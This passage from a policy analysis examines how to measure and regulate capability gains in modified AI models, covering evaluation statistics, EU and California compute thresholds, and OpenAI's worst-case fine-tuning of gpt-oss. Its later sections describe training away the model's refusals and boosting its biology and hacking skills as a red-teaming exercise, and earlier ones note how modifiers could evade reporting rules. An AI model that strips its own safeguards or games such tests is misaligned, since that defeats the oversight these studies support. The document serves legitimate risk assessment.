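| 400 | Independent | 3.5 points | 3.4 | 5.1 to 18.9 points |
| 400 | Paired | 2.5 points | 4.8 | 7.1 to 16.9 points |

Pairing helps only to the extent that the two models tend to miss the same questions. If the fine-tuned model had correctly answered 31 questions that the original missed, and the original 19 that the fine-tuned model missed, the totals would be unchanged but the gap would still be about 1.7 standard errors. A modified model usually resembles its original closely, so pairing should be especially useful. The public collection of tests described in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*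 (2025) includes free software for both the paired and unpaired calculations.

Another error is to treat related questions as independent. If 400 questions cover 80 programs, with five questions about each, they contain less information than 400 unrelated ones. Miller recalculated standard errors for real models. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct figure was about three times the one that assumes independence, and on a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, it was 1.88 times. If the 1.88 ratio applied to the security company's 400 questions, its gap of 3.4 standard errors would shrink to 1.8 and become inconclusive again. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

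Asking each question several times also reduces noise, because a model may answer differently each time. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* is about changes in how a model tends to behave, but testers could also use its safeguards when measuring capability. They would first compare two samples from the same model to see whether the method finds a difference where none exists. They would also try the method on a known change to confirm that it can detect one.

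The tester also decides in advance how small a difference must be to be treated as no difference. Otherwise, a modifier that finds no significant gain may conclude there is none. In the first row of the table, the true change could be anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 26 points. A modifier that wants to claim a gain of no more than 5 points needs a range that ends below 5.

A modifier that runs many tests risks finding a gain where there is none, because about one test in 20 will show a "significant" difference even if the model has not changed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions, and claims about which model ranked higher held up only with both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. A merged model needs such a correction even for a single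 test, because it has several originals. Its maker should compare it with each of them and pay most attention to the strongest, since anyone could already have used that one.

The number of questions limits how small a gain a test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 45%, the company would need about 1,500 questions without pairing, or about 760 if the two models' answers are as closely related as in the example. The hacking tests that Wei and colleagues used contain far fewer: 90 usable tasks in InterCode CTF, 200 in a set from New York University and 40 in Cybench. Modifiers can detect large gains with tests of this size, but they will miss many small ones.

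### Measuring change in the whole model

The security company knows which skill to test. A regulator might want to know more generally whether a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission released the study in October 2025 with five others, though the studies do not represent its position. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe ways to measure change directly and ways to estimate it from facts about the modification. They ran no experiments and set no thresholds, which they regard as a policy choice.

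Their preferred direct measure is a capability profile, which gives a model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on how difficult the tasks it can solve are. The change is the sum of the differences between the two profiles, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

*d* = |*C*₁(original) − *C*₁(modified)| + … + |*C*₄(original) − *C*₄(modified)|

If the original model scores 3.0, 3.2, 2.5 and 2.8, and the modified model scores 3.0, 3.4, 2.5 and 3.4, the distance between them is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If someone else then modifies that model and raises its third score by 0.3, the distance from the original becomes 1.1. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this formula partly because successive changes add up, as long as one does not raise an ability that another lowers. This is useful for the long chains of derivatives on model hubs, where each step may be small. They also describe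 an alternative, the largest change in any single ability, which would stay at 0.6 in this example.

The other direct measure looks at the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a formula called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate observed agreement, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, adds up the products for each question and averages the sums over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. A value of 1 means that the models always choose the same answer with certainty, and 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would.

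A simpler version of κ uses only the answer each model chose. In the 100-question example, if every question has four options, expected agreement is 0.40 × 0.52 for questions both models get right, plus 0.60 × 0.48 × ⅓ for matching wrong answers, or 0.304 in total. Suppose the models give the same answer to 58 questions, of which both get 33 right and 25 wrong. Then κ is (0.58 − 0.304) / (1 − 0.304), or about 0.40. This version also works for hosted models that do not reveal their probabilities, but research that Pacchiardi and colleagues cite found it less informative.

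They prefer profiles because EU law defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and because profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. They accept that a profile would not detect a model's improvement at only a few specific tasks. A duty to report dangerous capabilities needs a measure that detects such narrow gains, because a model could become much better at designing toxins while its broad cognitive levels hardly changed. Comparing individual answers within a hazardous domain would be more sensitive.

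Neither formula distinguishes gains from losses. A model whose scores fell by 0.8 in total would be as far from the original as one whose scores rose by 0.8, and κ stays the same if the tester swaps the two models. Regulators could use these measures to pick out models that have changed a lot, but they would still need to compare the scores directly to know whether the change was a gain.

Both measures can also miss changes in how a model tends to behave. The sample record in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that recommends urgent care in 10.8% of cases, down from 29.0%. A test of medical knowledge might not reveal this safety problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such tendencies to the profile but leave the details to future work.

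Testing every modified model would be a burden, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that might predict how much a modification has changed a model. These include the modification's cost, the computation it used, the amount and variety of its data, and its strength, such as the number of parameters it affected. Each could be measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model.

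The same amount of computation can have very different effects. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, takes less computation than retraining every weight. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one, so a small amount of computation might destroy an ability that would take far more to create. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want experiments on each popular technique. Researchers would apply the technique at different strengths to several models, measure how the models' profiles change, and use a proxy only if it predicted those changes well. They doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

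They also count prompts, scaffolds and tools as changes to the system around a model, not to the model itself. A notification rule based on this approach alone would therefore miss gains that come from a better scaffold. Their list of techniques is not meant to be complete and omits merging.

### Gains expressed as training compute

An earlier study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), did include gains from tools and scaffolds. Because a rise of 5 points can mean very different things on different benchmarks, the study compared improvements by estimating how much more computation a developer would have had to use in the original training to get the same improvement.

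When an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, the researcher estimates the training compute *C′* that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. If a fine-tuned model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues used published results on models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM to estimate how much more training compute would give the same improvement as each post-training enhancement. Most enhancements were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and some to more than 20 times. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

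| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% |
| Training a model to browse the web | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Training a checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05%, but answers cost about 200 times as much |
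| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 across many tests | About 2.5% |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 in maths | About 10% |

The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and some of their comparisons involve models of different designs. They suspect that researchers tend to publish benchmarks that make their methods look good. A figure can also be very high because extra training hardly helps on a particular test, which makes the enhancement look better than it is. One way of estimating the gain from cleaned data combined with a voting method gave 1.2 million, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high. They trust the general pattern more than any single number.

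The study is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have built many of these techniques into their models, including tool use and step-by-step reasoning, so a modifier today starts from a stronger baseline and may gain less by adding them. The measure is also impractical for a modifier, who would need to test a family of similar models of different sizes on the same dangerous tasks. But the study's results are a reason not to judge a modification by its cost, since a change costing a thousandth as much as the original training improved results on some tests as much as a twentyfold increase in compute would have.

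### Newer measurements in cybersecurity and biology

More recent studies directly measure gains in dangerous or closely related skills. Wei and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and no outside help or data. The attacker could raise the system's score on the InterCode CTF test by more than 40% relative to the baseline by fine-tuning the model, improving the prompt or scaffold, or allowing more attempts. The test had only 36 tasks, originally written for high-school students, so the result is better evidence that a system can be improved with little compute than of what the improved system could do against a well-defended company.

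Legitimate security work produces gains too. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of models fine-tuned for security work. On average, they scored 7 to 14% higher than their base models on security tests. The two largest also scored higher than OpenAI's o1, a far more general model, on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about cyber threats. Such tests measure knowledge, not the ability to break into computer systems.

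Narrow training can have a much larger effect on a narrow task. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) describes a simulated game in which a model defends a computer network. Each model's score measured how far an opponent could exploit its strategy, so lower was better. Spreading the defence evenly, which takes no reasoning, scored 480. Every model tested without fine-tuning did worse, including commercial ones, the best of which scored 511. After fine-tuning, a small Mistral model scored 217. This is a defensive skill in a simplified game, but it shows that a model's general ability may be a poor guide to what it can do after specialised training.

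There is less public evidence for biology. In the best-known test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to make its own gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned version beat the company's closed o3 model on only one biology test, by one point. That result concerns language models, but other models work directly with biological sequences. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) points out that anyone with the weights of such a model can fine-tune it on public biological data. Testing only the released version would therefore reveal little about modified versions.

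AI systems can also do the fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes a benchmark in which an AI agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model, using any data and methods it chooses. Anyone who delegates a modification this way may not know exactly what the agent did, and would have to examine its records before describing the change in a report.

### Why a modifier may miss a gain

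Modifiers who want to test for dangerous skills may not be able to get the tests. Questions about handling pathogens are themselves sensitive, so their writers may share them with only a few trusted developers.

Computing costs may be a smaller obstacle than access. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a full audit of models fine-tuned in the ways it studied takes minutes to hours of computation. Tests of agents' hazardous capabilities are likely to take longer, especially with many attempts at each task. A public body that ran such tests for small firms could also keep the sensitive questions confidential.

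A modifier that obtains the right tests may still run them too weakly. If it allows one short attempt at each task, the original and modified models may both score close to zero and appear equally harmless. A determined user who allowed 30 attempts might find that the modified model succeeds at several tasks and the original at none. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower limit on what the model can do.

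Tests can also be too easy to show a gain. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most capable models with general benchmarks such as GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions. If a model already answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on such a test, its modified version can gain at most five points, and a rise to 98 would be only about 1.2 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. A test that is far too hard can't show a gain either, because both models score zero.

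General benchmarks can also miss changes in areas they don't test. *Bioalignment* (2026) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models to change their disposition towards biological systems. That disposition changed greatly, but scores on five general benchmarks stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the originals. The benchmarks showed that fine-tuning had not damaged the models' ordinary abilities, which is what developers usually want to know. They did not test hazardous biology, so they could not have shown a gain there. Gains can also appear outside the field of training, because different sciences draw on some of the same skills, as *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found for chemistry.

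The lack of a baseline is another obstacle, although some original developers publish useful figures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, covers tests on versions that the company deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. If the developer has published nothing, the modifier has to test both the original and its own version, which doubles the work.

Finally, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that a test of one fine-tuned version of a model does not describe the next, even when both come from the same data and settings. A company that retrains its model every month on new security reports could test the January version, correctly find no gain, and release a more dangerous version in June. Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe models that keep learning from their users after release. These models have no new version to prompt another test, so their modifiers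 would have to test them at regular intervals.

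## Which thresholds would trigger a report

Measuring a capability gain costs money and often gives an uncertain answer, so a law needs triggers that define when modifiers must measure and when they must report. A trigger could depend on the change itself, such as how much computation went into it, or on the result, such as a test score. Williams and colleagues argue that any such criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not so broad that it covers many harmless changes.

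Reporting criteria can be specific, such as a fixed amount of computation, or general, such as having reason to believe that a change made the risk unacceptable. General criteria are closer to what lawmakers care about and need fewer updates as techniques change, but people who modify models find it harder to know whether those criteria apply to them.

### Computation, cost, data and safeguards

Most existing thresholds are based on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Modifiers can usually estimate this figure, and a high figure suggests that they have the resources to comply. But computation is a weak proxy for risk. Removing safeguards takes little computation, and so did most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied. Modifiers could also stop just below the threshold. Thresholds based on cost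 have the same weaknesses, and cost also depends on what a modifier pays for processors.

Some changes involve no training, such as a scaffold that makes the model produce 100 answers and choose the best. Williams and colleagues list a rise in inference cost, the cost of running the model, as a criterion that would cover some of these changes. Nobody has yet established how much capability increases with a given rise in cost, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

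Williams and colleagues suggest counting the fine-tuning data when modifiers cannot calculate their computation. This is easy, but Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They conclude that nobody should presume that a change is harmless just because the dataset was small.

The type of training data is more closely related to danger. A rule could cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The modifier knows what is in the dataset before training starts, so it could report before the model gains a dangerous capability. However, Williams and colleagues point out that such data may be impossible to separate from general biology. A hospital that trains a model on papers about infectious diseases would not know whether the rule applied, and someone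 trying to avoid reporting could describe a dangerous dataset as ordinary biology.

Altered safeguards are a good sign of some risks, and anyone who alters them deliberately knows they have done so. A trigger based only on altered safeguards would miss gains like the security company's. It would also need a limit on which original models count, because a regulator might otherwise receive thousands of reports about uncensored copies of weak models.

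### Measured capability and the original safety case

A measured gain in a dangerous skill is the best proxy for risk because it is closest to what the report is about. But the modifier can only measure the gain after making the change, and chance or weak testing can make the score misleading. A modifier that would rather not report could test its model badly, so the law would have to prescribe the tests. Williams and colleagues note that using general benchmarks, which many developers already run, might reduce the work. These benchmarks would miss most narrow gains, though.

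Another possible trigger is a departure from the original developer's safety case. If the developer argued that its model was safe on the assumption that nobody would fine-tune it on virology data, anyone who did so would have to report it. The modifier could check this condition without testing the model, but would still need tests to check others, such as the model's inability to find unknown software flaws.

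This trigger depends on the developer making and sharing a sound safety case. A developer could also set conditions so narrow that almost every modification would break them, shifting responsibility to modifiers. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers include buffers (safety margins that allow for likely modifications) and state when a modifier has probably exceeded them.

The table compares these triggers. Williams and colleagues do not rate every trigger on every test, so some of the ratings are inferences.

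| Trigger | Good proxy for risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Excludes harmless changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used | Weak | Usually | No | Only if the line is high |
| Cost | Weak | Yes | No | Only if the line is high |
| Amount of data | Weak | Yes | No | Only if the line is high |
| Type of data | Good for some risks | In clear cases | Partly | No, because ordinary biology is hard to separate |
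| Altered safeguards | Good for misuse, but misses new skills | Yes, if deliberate | Fairly | Only if limited to powerful originals |
| Measured capability | Good | No | Only with prescribed tests | Yes |
| Departure from the safety case | As good as the safety case | Depends on the conditions | Depends on the conditions | Only if the margins are generous |

None of these triggers passes all four tests. The easiest to measure are mostly poor indicators of danger, so the fuller proposals combine several triggers.

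### The EU's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, roughly those who develop a model and put it on the EU market under their own name. The Act recognises that a model may be modified into a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models, a class the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

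Because few modifiers can judge what counts as significant, the Commission adds an "indicative criterion" based on computation. It also provides two fallbacks for modifiers who cannot be expected to know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it.

| What the modifier knows | The modification meets the criterion if it used more than |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute | One third of that figure |
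| Not the compute, but that the original is a systemic-risk model | One third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Not the compute, and the original is any other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

The figure of 10²³ comes from the Commission's rule of thumb for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Anyone who becomes a provider must document the modification and, if the original is a systemic-risk model, notify the Commission.

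The main criterion is relative because a single fixed threshold would be stricter for people who modify larger models. Fine-tuning a model with ten times as many parameters on the same dataset takes roughly ten times the computation. The Commission expects that a modification using more than one third of the original model's training computation will change the model significantly, and that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. It accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

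The most compute-intensive fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' table used about 10% of the original compute, well below the one-third criterion. However, Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after the initial run may have accounted for 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1, or two thirds as much as the initial run. OpenAI did that work on its own model, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final guidelines apply the compute threshold only to other actors. If those actors adopt similarly intensive training, more of them will exceed one third.

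Because of the fallbacks, a developer that keeps a model's training compute secret could turn customers who modify the model into providers. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just below the threshold at which systemic risk is presumed. A modifier who knows this figure can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without meeting the criterion. One who cannot find out or estimate it meets the criterion at 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a ninetieth as much.

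In hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modified the model. The European Commission decides this case by case, and control over the model's weights may be an important factor. A customer who only uploads data could therefore fall outside the rule if the company holding the weights counts as the modifier.

The guidelines are not binding, though the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Because the one-third figure only indicates a significant change, a modification that used little compute but produced a large gain in capability might still make someone a provider. In its answers to common questions, however, the Commission states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than one third of the original compute.

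*General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives one example of a modest change that stays well below the one-third threshold and another of substantial training that exceeds it and materially changes the model. It does not discuss a small amount of training that adds a dangerous skill. CMS advises modifiers to record why their changes do not make them providers. Following that advice would at least require a company with such a model to think about its capabilities.

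The criterion appears to be unchanged since July 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review its compute thresholds, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. But at the start of May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still gave only the original publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the end of July, dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026. The second date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025, because Mayer Brown describes the 10²³ threshold as current and mentions no new rule for modifiers.

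### Three questions about a modifier

Williams and colleagues sketch a test for deciding which modifiers should have duties, which combines specific and general criteria. It consists of three questions:

- Does the law already regulate the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
- Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
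- If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable? If so, it also has duties.

A regulator could list signs that the answer to the last question is yes. Williams and colleagues suggest three: the original developer explicitly warned against that kind of change, the modified model is significantly more capable than the original at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the modification used substantial computation.

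For the computation used in a modification, Williams and colleagues suggest a very high initial threshold, such as 10% of the compute threshold above which the law covers an original model. If the law covered models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for modifications would be 10²⁴ FLOP. This is always lower than the EU's criterion for such models, which is one third of the original model's compute and therefore more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Williams and colleagues admit that someone still needs to check whether high computation is a good sign of significant capability gains.

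The threshold is only one of the signs, so a modifier below it could still have duties if tests showed a marked gain. This again favours modifiers who never test. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves modifiers to judge the risk, but consider this flexibility necessary because possible changes vary widely.

Limiting the test to models the law already regulates keeps the number of cases manageable, but would exclude a heavily improved smaller model. Williams and colleagues recognise elsewhere that even a less advanced model could pose unacceptable risks after being significantly enhanced.

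### Computation and foreseeable consequences

Hacker and Holweg start from the EU's one-third criterion and add "consequence scanning", in which a modifier works through what might go wrong because of the change and who might suffer. The modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of the original compute or finds a major new risk, unless it has extensive evidence to the contrary. They think one third might be too high by itself but is defensible if the scan always accompanies it.

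The scan covers changes that use no training compute, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not usually make the company a provider, but connecting it to the files of an atomic oversight agency probably would. For this technique, the scan would apply the rule only to catastrophic risks. If a maintenance assistant relies on outdated manuals and a worker is hurt, it would leave the matter to liability law and the rules for AI systems.

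Hacker and Holweg set the bar much lower for fine-tuning. In another of their examples, a company trains a model on news reports and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They would make the company a provider even if it had used little computation. That may be sensible for a law that also protects reputations and prevents discrimination, but it would be too broad a trigger for reporting dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers could solve this by limiting the scan to a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

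The scan's reliability also depends on who does it. A company that adapts a model for hospitals might never think of pathogens, and one that did could play down the risk, since it would be judging its own work. Requiring a written scan would at least leave a record for a regulator to check later.

### California's vetoed thresholds

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set thresholds for modified models. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these models using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

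A version that did not meet both conditions would have remained a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But whoever made the modified version would have had no duty to tell anyone if it gained a dangerous capability.

The compute threshold was 30% of the minimum that would have brought an original model under the bill, close to the EU's one third. Requiring a minimum cost as well would have narrowed the rule over time, because the same computation becomes cheaper as processors improve. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

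### One model under each rule

Suppose a company takes an open-weight model that was trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10²³ FLOP on hazardous biology data. The fine-tuning uses one six-hundredth of the original computation, but that is still a lot of training. If the original model processed 15 trillion words, the fine-tuning would cover about 25 billion, counting repeated passes over the same text. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per processor and $2.50 per processor-hour, the fine-tuning would cost about $170,000.

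| Rule | Line | Where the biology model falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU criterion, original compute known | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 200 times below |
| EU fallback, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 33 times below |
| Williams and colleagues, compute sign | 10²⁴ FLOP, if the law covers models above 10²⁵ | 10 times below, but other signs may apply |
| Hacker and Holweg, consequence scan | No fixed line | Covered, because the data signals a major risk |
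| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations for the original and 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Outside the bill, because the original is too small |

No rule based on computation alone would cover this model. Williams and colleagues' other criteria probably would, because a company that deliberately trains a model on hazardous biology has reason to suspect that the model has gained dangerous capability. Their coverage would be clearer if the original developer had warned against such training or the company had tested the result. If the company also weakened the model's refusals without realising it, the question about safeguards would not apply.

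The effect of the 10% threshold also depends heavily on which law it belongs to. If a regulator set it at 10% of the EU's 10²³ FLOP line for all general-purpose models, it would be 10²² FLOP. The biology model would be at ten times that threshold, but many harmless models would also exceed it.

Suppose another company takes a general-purpose model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP to make it fluent in Finnish. The modification uses more than one third of the original compute, so the company would normally become a provider under the EU criterion, even though its model has probably gained no dangerous skill. The biology company would normally not become a provider, although its model may have gained the most.

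The biology model's gain would have to be measured. It could be small if the original model's training data already covered the material, and larger if the developer had kept hazardous material out of that data, because the fine-tuning would then add new information. The amount of computation used for fine-tuning does not show which case applies.

The EU's criterion makes more sense for its purpose, which is to decide who takes on a provider's continuing duties. A low threshold would impose those duties on thousands of small companies. A one-page report is a much lighter burden, so lawmakers could accept a lower threshold for it. But lowering the threshold would not be enough, because removing safeguards takes far less computation than the biology training, and adding a scaffold may take none.

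The criteria that are easy to check would be better used to decide who has to test. Hazardous training data, a deliberate change to safeguards, a warning from the original developer or heavy computation could each require the modifier to run a standard set of tests. The modifier would then have to report only if the tests showed a marked gain in a dangerous skill. The biology company would have to test its model because of its data, and the Finnish company could run the tests, find no such gain and file nothing.

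### Developers' own capability thresholds

The rule would still need to define a marked gain. One option is to borrow the thresholds that leading developers have published for their own models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

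Williams and colleagues cite these frameworks as examples of developers managing risk, but do not propose them as reporting triggers for modifiers. To use them this way, a developer would first have to translate each level into specific tests and a cutoff score below which it is confident that a model has not reached the level. It would then publish the original model's score and a reporting score set below that cutoff to leave a margin for error.

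Suppose a developer is confident that a model is safe only if it scores below 60 on the developer's biology tests. The original model scores 35, and the reporting threshold is 50. Someone who modified that model and raised its score to 52 would have to report. Someone who raised a much weaker model's score from 10 to 30 would not, even though the score had tripled. Under a trigger based only on improvement, the weaker model would count as the more serious case.

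The method works only if the original model is below the capability level. If it is already above that level, its developer is probably relying on safeguards to prevent misuse, and no modification can make it cross the level again. Two other triggers would then be needed: any significant change to the safeguards, and any clear gain in capability towards the next level.

OpenAI has already tested a modified model against these levels. It made a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss, partly to find out whether an attacker could push the model to High, and concluded that its own attempt had not done so. This is useful evidence of how much room remained below High, but a later modifier with better data or methods might get further.

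Developers choose their own thresholds and can change them. A company that wanted to attract modifiers could set its thresholds high so that few would have to report. Some developers publish no thresholds, and people who merge models could face conflicting ones. A regulator could solve these problems by setting common thresholds, using the developers' tests as a starting point. Modifiers would still need access to the tests, which is difficult to get for hazardous biology.

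### Small changes that add up

Each compute threshold applies to a single modifier's compute, but many parties modify popular open-weight models, one after another. Suppose that four companies in turn modify a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each using 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30% of the original compute. None meets the EU criterion, but together they have used 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than it took to train the original.

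The AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, consulted on the guidelines before publication. According to Hacker and Holweg, its proposal partly addressed this problem. A modifier would also have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute, added to the original's, took the total above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. For example, adding 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ would use less than a third of the original compute but bring the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵. Hacker and Holweg approve of this rule because it would stop companies from avoiding duties by dividing the work. The final guidelines' rules on modifiers do not include it.

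Companies under common control could also divide the work deliberately. Williams and colleagues describe a developer that sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning the parent is not allowed to do. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work. The EU guidelines already treat changes made on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own, but this does not help with four unrelated companies.

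Capability tests have the same problem if each modifier compares its model only with the one it started from. Suppose each of the four companies raises a model's score on a hacking test by 3 points. None is likely to detect such a small gain, and none would reach a trigger set at 10 points, but the last model would score 12 points higher than the first. If every modifier had to compare its model with the first one, the fourth company would have to report.

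That would put the whole burden on the fourth company, which did no more than the others and may not know which model came first. A fixed capability level is simpler because the company needs to know only what its own model can do. It also suits merged models, because merging needs almost no computation and someone could combine several models' skills without approaching any compute threshold.

A security company that retrains its model a little every month could stay below any limit that applies to a single training run. The limit should therefore apply to all the training since the company first downloaded the model, and its tests should compare the latest version with the original download instead of the previous month's version.

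## What original developers would have to tell modifiers

An original developer that tests risky modifications before release can give modifiers baseline scores and a reason to check whether their own changes increase dangerous capability. It would warn them of what it found and advise them which changes to avoid or test.

### OpenAI's test of its own model

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is an example of such testing. The company released two open-weight models under that name in August 2025 and studied the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* starts from a weakness in how developers of open-weight models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, had estimated possible harm. They measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to a version whose refusals someone has trained away.

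OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software, hazardous data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers then played the attacker, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the kind of answer the trainer wants. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its scores on general science questions held up.

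To improve the model's biology skills, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house datasets. Early tests had shown that it trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added practice examples with mistakes inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. They trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, blocked websites that published solutions, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

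| Test | Human score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% for experts | Above the experts (the released version scored 0% because it refused) |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
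| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks to attack | None, but OpenAI expects a professional to solve all five | 0% without hints |

OpenAI used o3 as its main yardstick because it had already placed that model below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on only one biology test, which covered laboratory know-how. In the model card, which covers the final release rather than the near-final version in the study, o3 is ahead on that test too. OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned version with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. At least one of them came close to it on most biology tests. SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, helped to run four more tests.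 On average, the fine-tuned version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

The model's hacking skill hardly changed, and the small improvement on professional challenges was within the margin of error. In 74% of its attempts, it did not try to use the browser. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up on a good approach too early. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

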